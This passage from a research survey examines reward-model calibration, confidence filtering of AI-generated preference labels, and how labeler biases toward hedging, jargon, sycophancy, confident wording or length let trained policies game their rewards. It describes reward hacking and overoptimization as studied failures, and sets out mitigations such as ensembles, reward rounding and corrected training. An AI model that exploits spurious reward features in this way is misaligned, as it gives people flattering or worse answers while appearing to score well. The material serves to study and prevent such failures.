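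| Source | What the probability is about | Preparation | Test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ* | better of two responses | ruled out settings with an ECE above 5% | RewardBench | below 10% |
| Peng and colleagues | better of two responses | Platt scaling on half of the test data | RM-Bench, middle level | 2.76% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | quality tier of one response | training on tier labels | RewardBench | 5.18% |
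| Thies and colleagues | best of four responses | none | RewardBench 2 | shown only in a chart |

The table therefore can't show which reward model is best calibrated. RewardBench is also a questionable test of calibration because some of its test data has leaked into training sets, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* acknowledges. A model can be accurate and rightly confident on pairs it has seen, yet poorly calibrated on new ones. The calibration curves for Gemma in He et al. add little to the comparison because they come without an ECE.

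### Language models as judges

A prompted judge's confidence can come from its token probabilities, a number it writes in its answer, or the share of its repeated verdicts that agree. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B above is close to an ordinary judge whose confidence comes from token probabilities, and its ECE of 26.72% is the worst in this section.

Token probabilities can still rank verdicts well. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, had Qwen3-14B answer "A" or "B" immediately, before any reasoning, and measured

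margin = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

This value is on the same scale as a reward margin, so applying a sigmoid to it gives the judge's confidence when A and B are the only options. Accuracy rose steadily with the margin on three preference datasets, which covered general requests, code and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues do not report expected calibration error (ECE).

They then trained the judge to reconsider its first verdict in writing. At test time, the judge reconsidered only when the margin was below 5. The table shows accuracy with no written reasoning, with reasoning only on pairs below that cutoff, and with reasoning on every pair.

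| Benchmark | First verdict only | Reasoning below a margin of 5 | Reasoning on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% |

The low-margin pairs accounted for 61% to 83% of the possible gain, so the margin helped identify which verdicts needed rechecking.

The table also gives indirect evidence of overconfidence. A margin of 5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.993, so a calibrated judge would get fewer than 0.7% of the verdicts above that margin wrong. The last two columns differ only on those verdicts. On RM-Bench, reasoning about them raised accuracy by 2.3 points, so at least 2.3% of all pairs had a confident first verdict that was wrong. This estimate is rough because it compares two benchmark averages, but it is more than three times the 0.7% limit for a calibrated judge. On RewardBench,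 the difference was only 0.4 points, which a calibrated judge could produce.

Training also made the judge less confident, even though its accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. A margin cutoff chosen before training would therefore have kept a different share of pairs afterward.

Agreement across samples is a coarser measure. With eight verdicts per pair, as in ConsistRM, the share that agrees with the majority can only be 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1, so a cutoff of 0.95 keeps only unanimous pairs. If a judge picks response A 80% of the time, all eight verdicts will agree by chance on about 17% of such pairs, and those pairs will appear completely certain. More samples would fix this but would not correct a biased judge.

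Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect because the developer only has to ask the judge for a percentage. But the judge generates that percentage as text, so it may not match either the token probabilities or the judge's accuracy. If the judge gives "90%" for most pairs, a threshold will keep or discard all of those pairs together. *CAMEL* does not compare its margin with stated confidence or with agreement across samples, so it doesn't show which of the three is the best filter. A developer can find out by collecting all three for the same few hundred human-labeled pairs.

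### What counts as right when people disagree

Calibration depends on whose verdict counts as correct. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer response B. A labeler that gives A a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated when judged against one randomly chosen person's preference. Against the majority vote of five randomly chosen people, A wins 84% of the time, so the same labeler is underconfident by 14 points. If the benchmark always counts A as correct, the labeler is underconfident by 30 points.

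*RewardUQ* makes the usual assumption that each response has a fixed true reward and that people's labels vary randomly around it, as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. If labels for a pair split 70 to 30, that disagreement is part of the data, and better training should bring the model's predicted probability to 0.7, not to certainty. Some researchers instead treat the reward itself as varying. Averaging over that variation flattens the sigmoid, so the same difference in average reward gives a probability closer to 0.5.

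Other researchers try to represent annotator disagreement directly. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and others, who train several reward functions so that the functions' combined prediction matches the split among annotators. A developer could then recognize contested pairs, although a threshold of 0.8 would still discard them.

Some work on reward models also uses "calibration" in an unrelated sense. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower, with ties counting as half. If a response scores higher than 90 of 100 sampled responses and lower than the other 10, its calibrated reward is 0.9.

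This calibration puts scores for different prompts on a common scale, but it doesn't compare them with human labels. If a reward model ranked every set of responses backward, the worst response in each set would have a calibrated reward close to 1. A developer therefore can't read a calibrated reward of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a preference label is right.

### Why unfamiliar responses matter most

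In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reward models on unfamiliar text. They tested a small reward model trained on English summaries by machine-translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
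| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the model's performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86% when the summaries changed language, while its accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in responses. Overconfidence was worst when the scrambling was light, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on clean text, although it is unclear whether the original preference still applied to such garbled responses.

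A newly trained policy's responses are probably unfamiliar in this mild way. They are fluent and on topic, so little about them would lower the labeler's confidence. Developers often reuse the same prompts from round to round, but each round of training changes the responses, and the reward model in this test was most vulnerable to such changes.

Even a perfectly calibrated labeler can become overconfident when the mix of responses changes. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.9 to two kinds of pairs and is right on 95% of the first kind and 70% of the second. If the first kind makes up 80% of these pairs, 90% of the labels are right, which matches the stated confidence. If a new policy then writes the responses and the two kinds become equally common, the labeler still gives a confidence of 0.9, but only 82.5% of its labels are right.

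LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with an energy score:

energy = −log(exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The energy is high when both scores are low. It correctly distinguished a pair with translated responses from an ordinary pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked better than confidence in the scrambling tests. But energy depends on the absolute level of the scores, which ordinary training on pairs leaves undetermined, so a cutoff chosen for one kind of prompt may not work for another.

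The exact figures from 2023 come from one small model and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Newer evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion, since both Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization and PerSPL worked less well on responses unlike those their labelers were trained on.

Peng and colleagues report a more encouraging result, which shows that a reward model can remain useful as the policy changes. While training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, they had their reward model pick the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM picked the responses. However, they did not measure their reward model's confidence on the new responses, and picking the best and worst requires a good ranking but not calibrated probabilities.

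### Auditing the retained pairs with human labels

A developer who wants to know how many wrong labels pass a filter can measure it directly. Suppose people check 400 randomly chosen pairs from the retained set and find 40 errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.1 · 0.9 / 400) = 0.029

so the true rate is probably between 7.1% and 12.9%. This needs far fewer labels than a full calibration curve. With 400 labels spread evenly over five confidence bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated labeler an ECE of about 0.035.

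The same audit is much less precise for subgroups. If 40 of the 400 pairs are about coding and four of those labels are wrong, the error rate is again 10%, but the margin of error is 9.3 points. The simple formula is also unreliable with so few errors, and the better Wilson interval gives a range of about 4% to 23%. To get a margin of 2.9 points for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the retained set, the developer would need 4,000 random labels, or 400 if they sample only from that subgroup.

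A rare type of labeling error can sharply reduce a reward model's accuracy on the cases it affects. In the conversations that Peng and colleagues used, users sometimes complained when a model had correctly refused a harmful request, and the complaint became a negative label. The researchers corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of some 186,000. When they trained the smaller reward model without these corrections, its accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A random audit of 400 labels would have contained about one of these errors.

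The auditors make mistakes too. If they are wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the labeler, a 10% disagreement rate implies that the labeler is wrong on only about 5.6%. Having several people review each disagreement helps, but it misses pairs where the auditor and the labeler made the same mistake, so some of the pairs on which they agree need review as well.

A developer who uses the audit to choose a threshold should then check that threshold on fresh labels. If they try ten cutoffs and keep the one with the fewest observed errors, its low error count is partly due to chance.

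### Ranking pairs, setting a cutoff and reusing it

Reward-model confidence is good enough to rank familiar pairs by likely accuracy, at least on average. In Peng and colleagues' test, the more confident half of the pairs had less than half the error rate of the rest, and *CAMEL* reports the same pattern for a prompted judge. These results support keeping the most confident N% of pairs, provided the developer separately checks the groups where superficial cues may mislead the labeler.

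A fixed confidence cutoff set without human labels is not good enough. A raw confidence of 0.9 may correspond to an accuracy well below 90%, and the low calibration errors come from models that researchers had tuned or rescaled to improve calibration. After temperature or Platt scaling on similar pairs, 0.9 is a reasonable starting cutoff, but the developer should rely on the error rate from an audit of the retained pairs.

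The cutoff and the constants used to set it need another check before they are reused on a new policy's responses. The change of policy may degrade ranking less than calibration, but there is little evidence for this. Human labels for a few hundred examples from the new retained set would show whether the old cutoff still gives the intended accuracy.

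## How confident labeling errors lead to reward hacking

A reward model that learns from systematic labeling errors may treat the feature behind them as a sign of quality, and a policy trained to score highly will then produce more of that feature. For a confidence filter to contribute, the labeler must favor a feature that people do not value, the filter must keep the resulting labels, a reward model must learn the feature from them, and a policy must exploit it. With DPO, the last two steps coincide because the policy is its own reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards built from AI labels inherit the labeling model's blind spots. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

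### Features that mislead labelers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly models respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. A second rewrite removed the exaggeration, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both responses in a pair. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment was used.

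The models preferred the exaggerated response more than 60% of the time, and their verdicts conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this conflict miscalibration, although it compares verdicts rather than probabilities, as calibration error usually does. People mildly disliked the exaggerated features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences, but a reward model clearly favored them, with an average correlation of +0.36.

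Disagreement varied widely around the average, depending on the feature. Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list-formatting pairs, because people liked the lists too. They disagreed more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, which is worse than random guessing. Prompted judges chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%. Each human percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points because it is based on 100 pairs per feature, but the largest gaps are much larger than that.

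Confident wording is another such feature. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a line to each response in RewardBench stating the response's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. This score is part of the text, not the labeler's probability. They chose the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so they carried no information about quality. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy that serves as an implicit reward model.

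| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs: chose the better response | 92% | 75% |
| Same good response twice: chose high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad response twice: chose high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence, worse with high: chose the better | 41% | 64% |

Adding one line made ArmoRM, otherwise a good labeler, wrong more often than right. The DPO model had a much weaker form of the same bias, so the size of the problem depends on the labeler.

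### Whether the biased verdicts pass the filter

This step has the least evidence. Both studies measure only which response scored higher, not by how much, so their results do not show how many of the wrong verdicts would pass a threshold of 0.8.

The closest measurement suggests the opposite, because most of the errors that Zhu and colleagues found on their training pairs had small margins. A filter would remove most errors from data like that. But their comparison pools all the pairs, so a small group with a misleading feature would barely affect it. In the constructed set of 10,000 pairs, for example, a filter lowered the overall error rate, but most of the remaining errors were systematic.

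A direct test would take little work. A developer could run the labeler on pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, record the margins, and count the wrong verdicts that pass the threshold. If 30% of the wrong verdicts on ordinary pairs passed, but 80% of those on pairs with an exaggerated feature did, the filter would be concentrating the bias.

### A small share of biased labels can be enough

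All four reward models in that study were trained on the same preference data. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had picked the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. From this slight lean, the reward models developed a preference for jargon that led them to disagree with most people on the rewritten pairs. Part of the disagreement may come from the rewriting, which separated jargon from the real expertise that often accompanies it in ordinary responses.

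Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the labels directly in *Discretizing Reward Models*. In most preference pairs, one response followed the user's instructions and the other did not, with no difference in tone. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers trained reward models on these mixtures, then used reinforcement learning to train policies against those reward models.

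The policies first became better at following instructions and then got worse. At 20%, they hedged constantly. When asked a riddle whose answer is a casino, one policy first suggested a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later in training put "possibly" into almost every sentence. At 10%, the decline was milder. The hedging labels were hard labels on ties, and none marked a wrong answer as better than a right one. Their consistency was enough to teach the policies to hedge.

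A simple model explains why so few labels can matter. Suppose the reward model gives w_c points for a correct answer and w_h points for a hedged one, and a share s of the pairs differ only in hedging. The loss then splits into two parts:

loss = (1 − s) · (loss on correctness pairs, which depends only on w_c) + s · (loss on hedging pairs, which depends only on w_h)

The best value of w_h depends on how consistent the labels are, not on s. It follows the same formula as the best margin under noisy labels, ln(q / (1 − q)). If 90% of the correctness labels are right, w_c is 2.20. If 95% of the hedging labels favor hedging, w_h is 2.94, and a hedged wrong answer outscores a direct correct one. This holds whether hedging pairs make up 20% of the data or 1%. A smaller share only slows learning, which still helps in practice because training stops long before the weights reach their best values.

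A confidence filter won't reliably lower w_h, because it discards the pairs the labeler labeled with low confidence and keeps those on which it most consistently preferred hedging.

### How a mostly accurate reward selects the worst response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a reward that looks reliable until a policy optimizes it. In it, a policy can write three responses to a prompt. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

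| Response | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average quality is 0.743, and reward and quality are positively correlated because the bad response is rare. But the bad response has the highest reward, so as the penalty for drifting from the starting policy shrinks to zero, the trained policy comes to produce only that response, and quality falls to 0.4.

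The example also extends to preference pairs, although Gans does not apply it to them. If the policy writes two responses independently, they differ 51.94% of the time. In 48.02% of all draws, the pair is good against fair, which the reward ranks correctly. In another 3.92%, the pair includes the bad response, which the reward wrongly ranks first. The reward therefore orders 0.4802 / 0.5194, or about 92%, of differing pairs correctly, close to the 94% that the best reward models reach on RewardBench.

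The margins are 0.14 between good and fair responses, 0.02 between good and bad, and 0.16 between fair and bad. The original example also has no filter. If we add one that keeps only pairs with margins above 0.15, only the pairs of fair and bad responses remain, and all of their labels are wrong.

Margins this small correspond to confidences barely above 0.5, but multiplying all the rewards by 20 leaves the ranking unchanged and gives more familiar confidences of 0.94, 0.60 and 0.96. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the good–fair and fair–bad pairs, and 96% of their labels are correct. Raising the threshold to 0.95 keeps only the fair–bad pairs, all of which are labeled incorrectly. Real margins vary within each kind of pair, so the change would be less abrupt, but a stricter threshold can still make the labels less accurate whenever the spurious feature produces the largest margins.

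The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty also shows what happens between light and heavy optimization. The figures below use the original rewards, and a lower β means a weaker penalty.

| Penalty β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
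| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| 0.002 | 0.640 | 0.401 | 99.9% |

The reward rises at every step, but true quality rises only at first, because the policy is mostly replacing fair responses with good ones. Once few fair responses remain, the policy can gain more reward only by replacing good responses with bad ones.

### Overoptimization curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made measuring this rise and fall a standard way to study reward hacking with their 2023 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the gold reward to label preference pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

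They measured the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The gold reward for this method approximately followed

gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

which peaks at d = a / (2b). The constants a and b depended on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it had learned from.

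Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, isolated one possible cause of reward hacking. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest proxy scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Although the proxy was wrong only in that range, the true reward from best-of-n sampling eventually fell as n grew.

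A fault that affects only the top 5% of responses is easy to miss in a test on random pairs. Two random responses both avoid that group 90% of the time, so the proxy ranks at least 90% of random pairs correctly. But best-of-n sampling targets those responses. The chance that at least one of n responses is in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten responses and 92% for 50. In the experiment, a softer selection rule, which favors high-scoring responses but doesn't always pick them, achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n at around 50 samples and above.

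Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labeled by a gold reward model, in some cases with 25% of the labels flipped at random. In some runs, the true reward again peaked and then declined. They prove that for a broad class of selection methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. For the softer rule, this point comes where the proxy's ranking and the true reward have zero covariance among the responses the rule currently selects.

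The same condition applies to a policy trained with a drift penalty. True quality keeps rising as long as reward and quality are positively correlated among the current policy's responses. In the three-response example, the correlation is positive at a β of 0.1 but negative at 0.01. A developer can estimate the correlation during training by having people rate a new sample of the current policy's responses. Ratings of the starting policy's responses would be misleading, because reward and quality are positively correlated among those responses.

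### Overconfidence changes the strength, misranking the direction

Khalaf and colleagues describe their proxy as miscalibrated at the high end, but its fault is that it ranks responses incorrectly. An overconfident reward model may rank responses correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. These two faults affect a policy differently.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. Overconfidence that scales up every reward by the same factor therefore makes optimization stronger. In the three-response example, doubling the rewards raises true quality from 0.82 to 0.86 when β is 0.1, but lowers it from 0.78 to 0.55 when β is 0.01. Temperature scaling a reward model before training a policy is another way of setting β.

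If the reward model ranks every response correctly, stronger optimization can't lower the expected quality. If the bad response had a reward of 0.40 instead of 0.64, for example, average quality would rise toward 0.9 as β fell, however exaggerated the margins were. When the bad response is ranked first, the policy moves toward it as optimization continues, and rescaling the rewards changes only how soon it gets there.

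Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it separates the two completely. In the same example, quality peaks at 0.844 with four samples and is below its starting value of 0.743 with 19 or more. Multiplying the rewards by any positive constant doesn't change these numbers.

When a developer trains the next reward model on hard synthetic labels, the labeler's overconfidence affects that model only by changing which pairs pass the confidence cutoff. Misranking has a more direct effect. If the labeler ranks the worse response higher in a pair that passes, the reward model is trained to do the same.

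### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

One way to guard against a faulty reward is to train several reward models and distrust the responses on which their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of combining the scores, taking the lowest one or subtracting a penalty for variance from the average. In the experimental set-up from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, both methods nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. They also worked when a quarter of the labels were flipped at random.

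Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members often make similar errors. Models from separate pretraining runs made better ensembles than models that differed only in their fine-tuning.

Both results make sense in the three-response example. Suppose five reward models all give the good response 0.62, and give the bad one 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. The bad response still averages 0.64, so averaging alone ranks it above the good one. Ranking responses by their lowest score, or by their average minus the variance, puts the good response first, because the bad one gets only 0.2 or 0.52. But if all five models have learned the same spurious feature and give the bad response 0.64, the variance is zero and the bad response ranks first under either rule.

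Labels from a single biased labeler are likely to produce the second case. Using different labelers for different members should help more, unless the labelers all favor the same features. Bharadwaj and colleagues found shared biases in reward models and prompted judges, which suggests that labelers often do favor the same features.

A low-compute approximation of an ensemble may not help. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four scores from the same reward model, each computed with different units switched off, and tested the result on prompts with several equally good answers. Averaging did not improve the balance between separating good answers from bad ones and scoring equally good answers alike for any of the four reward models.

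### Rounding rewards into groups

Viswanathan and colleagues propose a different use for those repeated scores. A reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, and a policy can learn to exploit the differences. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

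The method uses the repeated scores to estimate how uncertain each reward is. It then groups responses whose rewards are probably within a distance Δ of each other, and replaces each reward with its group's rank, a whole number. Responses in the same group earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward one over another.

In the three-response example, a Δ of 0.05 would group the good and bad responses together, because their rewards differ by only 0.02. Even with the weakest possible penalty, the policy would then keep writing them in their original proportions of 49 to 2, and average quality would be 0.88 instead of 0.4. But if the bad response had a reward of 0.80, it would be 0.18 above the good one, which is only 0.14 above the fair one, so any grouping by distance that merged good and bad would also merge good and fair. Rounding removes a bias only when it is small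 compared with real differences in quality, and the confident errors that pass a filter may not be small.

Results with real reward models are encouraging but uneven. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two strengths of drift penalty, then tested it on mathematics and instruction-following. Rounding the rewards improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. The largest gains came with ArmoRM, including a rise from 20.8% to 45.1% on one mathematics test.

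None of the other 14 comparisons counted as a significant loss, although one average fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. The three runs behind the lower average varied widely because one started answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. One standard deviation over three runs is also a lenient test for a gain.

In the hedging experiment, rounding reduced the hedging and preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions. Clipping extreme rewards, a simpler remedy, worked well when hedging pairs made up 10% of the data but failed badly at 20%.

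### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows which feature misleads the reward model can train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, and retrained the reward models on the edited pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had not favored those two features more than people did.

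Leng and colleagues retrain the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones, rather than penalizing confident wording everywhere. Readers can then still use stated confidence to judge how reliable an answer is. On a test of school mathematics, a Llama3-8B policy trained with the corrected reward had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than one trained with the original, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

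A blanket length penalty can do worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The results are averages over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
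| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training left stated confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which optimization shifts from length to a related feature. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already favor responses that sound sure. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may explain some of the loss in factual accuracy.

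The correction may look successful in an ordinary test. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that removes the average relationship between reward and length. Across all prompts, the typical size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter responses higher rewards, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Policy training compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects it.

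They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of preference pairs, including calibration, can guarantee that a reward is safe to optimize. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, which differ only in the starting policy. Every score on the test set, even agreement with the true reward, is identical in all four. Yet training succeeds cleanly in one case, produces a different kind of shifted bias in each of two others, and overcorrects in the fourth, which lowers true quality.

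Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out that it had only shifted the bias. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, stated confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

### The experiment that would connect the steps

A brief search found no experiment that varies the label threshold or the labeler's calibration and then measures gold reward as optimization gets stronger. The closest results cover parts of this setup.

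Afzali and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs raised the win rate under a gold reward model, by 1.8 to 4.9 points for OPT-1.3B depending on the dataset. This shows that filtering can help at one level of training, but not whether it would make the gold reward peak earlier or later under stronger optimization.

*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) compared different confidence thresholds. The model answered each unlabeled question seven times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. After DPO training on the questions that met the threshold, accuracy was 82.5% at a threshold of 0.8, 83.1% at 0.7, 85.7% at 0.5 and 83.0% at 0.3. The best threshold was fairly loose, but the task was to identify product attributes, which have correct answers, and the study did not measure gold reward.

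*RePO* (2025) comes closest to showing an overoptimization curve. As its filter on preference pairs became stricter, win rates judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. The study measured how far optimization had gone by the policy's average reward margin. But its filter is part of the policy's training loss rather than a cutoff on a labeler's confidence.

The missing experiment could use the established gold-reward set-up but give the labeler a known bias, such as a preference for length, instead of flipping labels at random. Researchers would filter the labels at several confidence thresholds, keep the same number of pairs each time, and train a reward model on each set. They would then optimize policies against each reward model at several strengths and measure the gold reward. If a stricter threshold mainly removes harmful errors, the gold reward should peak higher and under stronger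 optimization. If it concentrates the bias, the gold reward should peak under weaker optimization, even when the retained labels are more accurate on average.
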